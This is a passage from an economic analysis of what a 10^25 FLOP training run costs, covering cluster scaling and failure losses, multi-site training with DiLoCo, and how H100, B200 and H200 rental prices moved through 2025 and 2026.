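Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate when moving data would slow down even a perfectly engineered cluster. Because an H100's memory is slow compared with its arithmetic, the matrices it multiplies in FP8 should be at least about 900 numbers on each side. Spreading a run over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, and once the pieces are below this size, the chips start to wait for data.

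With 2024 hardware and a three-month deadline, they find that utilisation starts to fall significantly at about 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times larger than this run. In their formula, this limit is proportional to the square of the run's length, so a run a tenth as long has a limit a hundred times lower. The shorter run needs a larger cluster, and the model that can use that cluster efficiently is smaller.

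Applying the formula to 10^25 FLOP gives a minimum of about three days (90 ÷ √1,000) on roughly 100,000 H100s. The compute limit used in the formula could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. If the true limit is ten times lower, the minimum is nine days, and if it is a hundred times lower, 28 days. The model is also optimistic because it leaves out failures and imperfect software. Still, it suggests that most of the losses in a run of one or two months come from engineering that developers can improve.

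Beyond the limit, adding GPUs quickly raises the cost of the run. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the cluster raises the rental cost by 19 to 26 per cent. When the bottleneck is latency, the fixed delay before a message or calculation can start, extra GPUs do not shorten the run, so doubling the cluster doubles the cost.

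### Failures

Hardware failures also cost more in larger clusters. The number of failures in a run does not depend on the size of the cluster, because half as many chips run for twice as long. But one failure usually stops every chip, so each failure wastes more chip-hours in a larger cluster:

share of time lost = number of chips × time lost per failure ÷ average time between failures of one link

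On Patel and Nishball's assumptions, with one link per chip and a ten-minute restart, each failure costs up to 13 minutes and the losses are at most:

| H100s | Failures per day | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 8,192 | 4.5 | 4.2% |
| 16,384 | 9.0 | 8.3% |

Meta's interruptions on Llama 3.1 405B, which took less than a tenth of the time on up to 16,384 H100s, fit this pattern.

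With both these failures and the fall in Meta's utilisation included, the 10^25 FLOP run would take 35 days and cost $16.0 million on 8,192 H100s, or take 19 days and cost $17.4 million on 16,384. Each day saved would cost about $92,000, which is worth paying if the company expects the model to earn more than that per day. Faster recovery would lower this cost. If a cluster of 16,384 chips lost one minute per failure instead of thirteen, the share of time lost to failures would fall from 8.3 to 0.6 per cent.

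### Training across several data centers

Some developers spread a training run over several sites, mainly because no single site has enough electricity. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 sites next to American gas power plants with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. In about 100 days, the cluster would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 5,000 times as many as the run priced here. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch, and all the sites would combine their updates after every step.

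Epoch AI estimated that a training step would take nearly five seconds and allowed 250 milliseconds for the sites to exchange updates, so that waiting for the network would lengthen the run by at most 5 per cent. Light in fiber needs about 24 milliseconds to cover the distance. Sending the updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes most of the remaining time and requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centers, excluding the chips.

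The case for splitting a run across sites is much weaker at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the cost of burying fiber at about $53,000 per kilometer, regardless of how much data it carries. A new 1,000-kilometer connection would cost about $53 million, over three times the rent for the whole run. There is also little need to split the run for power, because 8,192 H100s draw only about 10 megawatts, and the sites in Epoch AI's plan have 300 to 800 megawatts each. Splitting such a run makes sense only for a developer that already has chips at several sites with good connections between them.

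Even at the largest scale, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it. Long-distance links add points of failure and complicate the software, and the developer has to get permits in several places. A single campus also lets the developer adopt future training methods that need more communication.

Developers can reduce the traffic by synchronising less often, at some cost in quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* measured that cost for DiLoCo. In the main experiments, the sites averaged the changes to their separate copies every 30 steps and applied the average to a shared model, from which they all continued. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text:

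| Copies trained separately | 2.4 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1% | −0.18% | −0.19% |
| 4 | +0.3% | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| 8 | +1.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

DiLoCo with two copies of the model did slightly better than ordinary training. It also did better with only one copy, so the gain comes from how DiLoCo updates the model and not from splitting the work.

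These small differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. In the paper's fit, loss is proportional to model size to the power of −0.095. Compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of training text grows in proportion. A loss 0.29 per cent higher is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of the compute, so η is about 0.94 for four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model.

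It is fairer to compare four copies with DiLoCo on a single copy, because a developer with one cluster could use that too. The efficiency loss is then about 10 per cent. The fit also leaves out the irreducible training loss, which no model can avoid. Including it, at the value from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication, raises the efficiency loss to about 18 per cent.

For the 10^25 FLOP run at $2.35 per chip-hour, replacing the lost compute would cost $1 million to $4 million. Eight copies would cost more, since even the 2.4-billion-parameter model lost about a fifth of its compute, according to the paper's fit.

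In return, the sites can use much slower connections. In simulations of Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while DiLoCo with synchronisation every 100 steps needed 34. Synchronising less often raises the loss, though less for larger models.

It is uncertain whether the penalty shrinks further at 10^25 FLOP. With four copies, it fell from 2.0 per cent for a model with 35 million parameters to 0.3 per cent for one with 2.4 billion, but it did not fall between 4 and 10 billion. The compute-optimal model for this run would have 312 billion. Until someone publishes a comparison nearer that size, a developer considering several sites should try values of η from about 0.8 to 0.95 in the search, and choose several sites only if they are still cheaper than a single cluster at the low end of that range.

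## How hardware prices move the estimate

The example run takes 7.0 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation, and it can cost $12 million or $32 million depending on when and how the developer rents the chips. SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, which brings the run to $12 million. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it costs $16.5 million. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its on-demand price (for renting by the hour with no commitment) from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. At $4.50, the run costs $32 million.

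### Separating the date from the contract

Only the first two prices are directly comparable, because both are for one-year contracts and come from the same survey. The five months between them account for the 38 per cent difference. The Nebius price is from a different date, is for a different type of contract and covers a single provider.

The price table published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* helps to separate these effects. It gives an on-demand range of $2.20 to $3.00 for October 2025, the same month as the $1.70 figure. For October 2026, EconoTimes reported a median advertised rate of $3.53.

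| Price | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $11.9 million | |
| On-demand, October 2025 (middle of the range) | $2.60 | $18.3 million | 1.53× |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $24.8 million | 1.36× |
| Nebius on-demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $31.6 million | 1.27× |

By this estimate, the contract accounts for more of the gap than the passing of a year, and Nebius charges about a quarter more than a typical provider. The split is rough because the two surveys cover different providers.

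The largest cloud companies charge more still. IntuitionLabs cites a median on-demand rate of $7.89 per H100-hour on those clouds, against $4.17 at specialist GPU clouds. Amazon also sells reserved blocks of GPU time. Westenberg (2026), in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, puts their price at $5.19 per H100-hour in August 2026 and $5.97 in October, which raises the estimated cost of the run from $36 million to $42 million.

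Short commitments were also expensive for newer chips. In November 2026 the data center company IREN told investors it had signed a five-year contract worth $22 million a year per megawatt and a shorter one worth over $40 million, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. If those contracts cover GB300s, SemiAnalysis's figure of about 480 chips per megawatt implies prices of roughly $5.20 and $9.50 per chip-hour.

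On-demand prices are a poor basis for estimating the cost of a run this size. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and few providers would rent out 8,192 linked chips by the hour even when supply was plentiful.

### Rents from 2023 to the end of 2026

SemiAnalysis reports the range that covers the middle half of the contract prices it collects, assuming the customer pays about a quarter in advance. The cost column uses the midpoint of each range.

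| Period | One-year H100 contract | Cost of the run | SemiAnalysis composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $21.4 million | None |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $20.9 million | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $16.5 million | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $14.0 million | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $13.7 million | $3.34 |
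| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $11.9 million | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $12.5 million | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $16.5 million | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $16.9 million | None |

The rise in early 2026 took contract prices back to where they had been two years before, still below the level of 2023.

The data company Silicon Data reported that the H100's rental price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). An index of actual transactions was at $2.74 in mid-October. IREN said in November that it had signed new contracts for its H100s at double the original price.

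In late November, rental prices showed signs of starting to fall. SpaceX, which rents data center capacity to other AI companies, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200, GB200 and their successors) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to SemiAnalysis, as reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. In early December SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10 per cent in November. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) describes this as the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts.

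SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that rents for large clusters with fast links were still rising, and that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs with modest networks had become cheaper. He was not a neutral observer, because he was trying to rent GB300s while his company was renting out others. If he is right, the price cuts do little to lower the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, which needs fast links even on 4,096 GB300s.

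### Why rents rose in 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose instead, which SemiAnalysis attributes partly to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, largely because of its programming tools. Open models spread, image and video generators used more capacity, and newly funded AI companies sought chips.

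Higher memory prices reduced the supply of new machines. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of server memory were four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Owners of H100s that were already installed didn't need to buy new memory, and they faced less competition.

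By March no capacity was left. Customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September, and AI companies were renewing their old H100 contracts, so those chips did not return to the market. According to 华尔街见闻, buyers had signed contracts of up to five years for nearly all new chips, which left the market for shorter rentals thin and distorted its prices.

The November fall fits this account. It came as SpaceX and partners of Nvidia prepared to put a lot of capacity on the short-term market, along with about 300 megawatts that new US export rules had taken away from foreign customers. SemiAnalysis had argued in the spring that prices were more likely to rise than fall, and they rose for about seven months. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals, so it has a stake in the market it describes.

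Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, compares jumps in the B200's rental price with the release dates of new AI models and finds that every major release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump. This is weak evidence of a link, because releases were so frequent that a jump at almost any time would have followed one.

### What each index measures

Providers of on-demand compute keep their prices fixed while the share of chips in use rises and falls, then raise them in one step once nearly all the chips have been busy for long enough. List prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump, often after contract prices have already moved.

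The published indexes mix these kinds of price in different proportions:

| Index | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contract | A monthly survey of providers and customers, checked against deals |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly prices from many clouds and marketplaces, with the largest clouds counting for more; for the H100, also the contract survey |
| Ornn | Settled prices |
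| Silicon Data | Hourly figures combined from about 100 sources |
| S&P Global Energy (from late 2026) | On-demand and interruptible services open to the public in the United States |

The estimate depends heavily on which price series is used. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 while its one-year contract price rose 38 per cent, so an analyst using the composite would have found that the run became 1 per cent cheaper. For the B200, Silicon Data reported a rent of just under $5 at the start of 2026, while Ornn reported $2.31 in early March. The same run on B200s would cost about $15 million at Silicon Data's price and $7 million at Ornn's. Silicon Data's figure probably includes more advertised prices, though the two months between the readings may explain some of the gap.

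Tunguz claims that short-term prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. Early 2026 doesn't fit this well, because H100 contract prices were already rising in February, before B200 short-term rental prices reached their low in March. This is a loose test because the chips are different.

Some of the index companies also do business in the market they measure. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Ornn finds capacity for start-ups, while Silicon Data does not act as a broker. Ornn also wants to sell futures, contracts that fix a later price, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led Ornn's first funding round through its crypto fund. This does not make Ornn's figures wrong, but a16z is not an independent source when it publishes them.

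Press reports of one such a16z post, from October 2026, differ on how much the H100's rental price had risen since January. Asianet Newsable gives 35 per cent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 54 per cent.

The rise was almost certainly 35 per cent. The Russian article's figures run from 9 per cent for the A100 to 143 per cent for the H200, but Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents stood above the level they would have had if chips lost value evenly over six years. This fits the H100. A rent that fell evenly to zero over six years would have lost about 13 per cent between January and mid-October, so a 35 per cent rise would put the actual rent 55 per cent above that level (1.35 ÷ 0.87 = 1.55). The same calculation does not reproduce the figures for the H200 and B200, so a16z may have used a different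 starting price for those chips.

### When prices change the choice of chip

Prices can also change which chip is cheapest for the run. At equal utilisation a B200 is the better choice while it rents for less than about 2.3 times as much as an H100, the break-even price ratio, or 2.1 times at the speeds Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3. On Ornn's index the B200 went from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, and the run followed:

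| Date | H100 rent | B200 rent | Run on H100s | Run on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.31 | $16.5 million | $7.1 million |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $4.95 | $16.9 million | $15.3 million |
| October 2026, Nebius on-demand | $4.50 | $8.50 | $31.6 million | $26.2 million |

In seven weeks or so the B200 lost nearly all of its advantage. At the speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3, the April costs are practically equal. For a developer still paying $1.70 under a contract from October 2025, the order reversed. Its H100s would do the run for $11.9 million, which was more than the B200s cost in March and less than they cost in April. (If it could sublet the H100s at April's price, the B200s would still come out slightly ahead.)

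The table uses contract prices for the H100 but short-term prices for the B200, which makes the H100 look better by comparison when short-term prices are high. Nebius's prices for the two chips are of the same kind, and at those prices the training run is clearly cheaper on the B200.

Later readings favor the H100 more strongly, with the same caveat. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 in late November. At that price the run costs $29 million on B200s, and the H100 is cheaper if it rents for less than $4.18. The transaction index was $2.74 six weeks earlier.

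The H200's ranking changed most clearly. It has the same peak speed as the H100, but its rent rose 160 per cent between January and October, compared with 35 per cent for the H100. In late November, Ornn's price for the H200 was $6.53 an hour, according to Sen. At that price, the run would cost $46 million. The H200's extra memory is most valuable for running large finished models, so demand for running models, more than for training them, probably drove up its rent.

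Ornn's paper *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) reports that rental prices reverse the usual ranking of chips for generating text with openly available models.

### Rising rents and the cost of owning

Rising rents have two opposite effects on the ownership estimate. They lower it by keeping old chips worth running for longer, which spreads the purchase price over more hours. They also raise it by increasing the rental income an owner gives up by using the chips itself.

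The effect of a longer life is easy to calculate from the $40,000 price per installed chip:

| Assumed life | Hardware cost per chip-hour | Hardware cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.52 | $10.7 million |
| 4 years | $1.14 | $8.0 million |
| 5.5 years | $0.83 | $5.8 million |
| 6 years | $0.76 | $5.3 million |

Companies have chosen depreciation periods across this range. Meta extended the period for most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Amazon shortened its period. Lenders to the cloud company CoreWeave assume that its hardware lasts six years and is worth nothing at the end, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

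The investor Michael Burry has accused large cloud companies of understating their costs by assuming long useful lives for their chips. Rental prices in 2026 have so far been evidence against his claim. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January.

The income given up is harder to see in company accounts. A chip's value to its owner is roughly the rent it can still earn, less the cost of running it. Running costs such as electricity, the building and staff come to about 43 cents an hour in the earlier breakdown of the H100's rent. In October 2025, an H100 with two years of use left could earn $1.27 an hour after those costs, or $22,300 if it were never idle. By March it had five months less to run, but the rent had risen to $2.35 an hour, so it could still earn $26,600 after running costs, about a fifth more than in October. A training run during those months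 would not have reduced the chip's value, and its real cost to the owner was the rent given up.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis's founder, Patel, argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. That may be true of what the chip can produce, but in his company's table the one-year rent is about a quarter lower than in early 2023.

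Owners can seldom turn a high resale value into cash. Cape Fear Advisors notes that owners rarely move a rack once it has power and cooling, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and another cloud company, Nscale, forbid them to sell their GPU servers. The chips' earnings under their next contract therefore matter more than their resale price, and that contract may be worse. According to Sen, Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, nearly a quarter below Ornn's price.

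### Projecting the cost of a fixed run

Forecasters usually divide today's cost by the expected growth in operations per dollar, compounded over the years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used a doubling time of 2.5 years, or a factor of 1.32 a year. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 1.49 a year.

SemiAnalysis's rents allow a check. The table starts from the $21.4 million that the run would have cost on a one-year contract in the first half of 2023 and compares the 2.5-year trend with the H100's actual rent:

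| Date | Cost on the trend | Cost at actual H100 rents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $10.7 million | $11.9 million |
| March 2026 | $9.5 million | $16.5 million |
| October 2026 | $8.1 million | $19.2 million (transaction index) |

The trend matched the actual cost almost exactly for two and a half years, but a year later the actual cost was more than twice the trend. Switching to the newer B200 would have helped in March, when a run at Ornn's B200 price cost less than the trend implied. It would not have helped by August, when Silicon Data's price of $5.50 to $5.80 per GPU-hour put the run on B200s at about $17 million.

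Epoch AI's trend describes chip performance per dollar of purchase price. Rents can move away from the trend without making it wrong, because they also include the provider's margin. An H100 costs its owner about $1.57 an hour, including the building. One-year rents left a margin of 13 cents in October 2025 and 78 cents in March 2026, and October's transaction price left $1.17. Servers bought in 2026 cost more because of memory, so the margin on new clusters is smaller. A forecaster would do better to project the $1.57 along the trend and treat the margin as a separate guess about how scarce chips will be.

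When a developer could afford the run depends heavily on the starting price. Suppose a developer has $5 million and operations per dollar improve by a factor of 1.49 a year. Starting from the October 2025 contract price, it could afford the run at the end of 2027. Starting from the March 2026 price, it could do so in early 2029, and from Nebius's October price, in the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI's 2023 report also forecast the cost of the most expensive training run of the day. Its best guess for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million, which is inside the interval and 29 per cent above the best guess.

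Much of the success came from judgement. The largest run in the 2023 data, Google's Minerva, cost $3.27 million by Epoch AI's method, which assumed that developers replaced their hardware after two years. Extending that cost at the general trend of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year gives just under $100 million for mid-2025, a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate. The trend fitted only to large systems gave $80 million for a large system in 2030. The report reached $380 million by adjusting for known biases in its cost estimates, partly by intuition.

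Its guess that growth after 2025 will be 1.6 times a year seems less reliable, because Cottier and colleagues measured much faster growth of 2.4 times a year.

### What an estimate has to state

A price for 10^25 FLOP means little without the conditions behind it. These are the differences that each condition makes on H100s:

| Condition | Comparison | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Date | One-year contract, October 2025 and March 2026 | 1.38× |
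| Contract term | One-year and on-demand, October 2025 | 1.53× |
| Precision | FP8 at 35 per cent and BF16 at 40 per cent | 1.75× |
| Utilisation | 54 and 37 per cent, both in BF16 | 1.46× |

Multiplied together, these come to 5.4. Two analysts could both work correctly and still be that far apart.

In mid-October 2026, 10^25 FLOP on H100s in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation cost about $19 million at transaction prices, within a range of $14 million to $27 million. The low end assumes the benchmark's 54 per cent utilisation, and the high end assumes Meta's 37 per cent and the median advertised rate. The transaction index does not correspond to a single contract length, so a buyer should replace it with a quote for the number of months and chips needed. In FP8 at 35 per cent utilisation, the central estimate would be $11 million.
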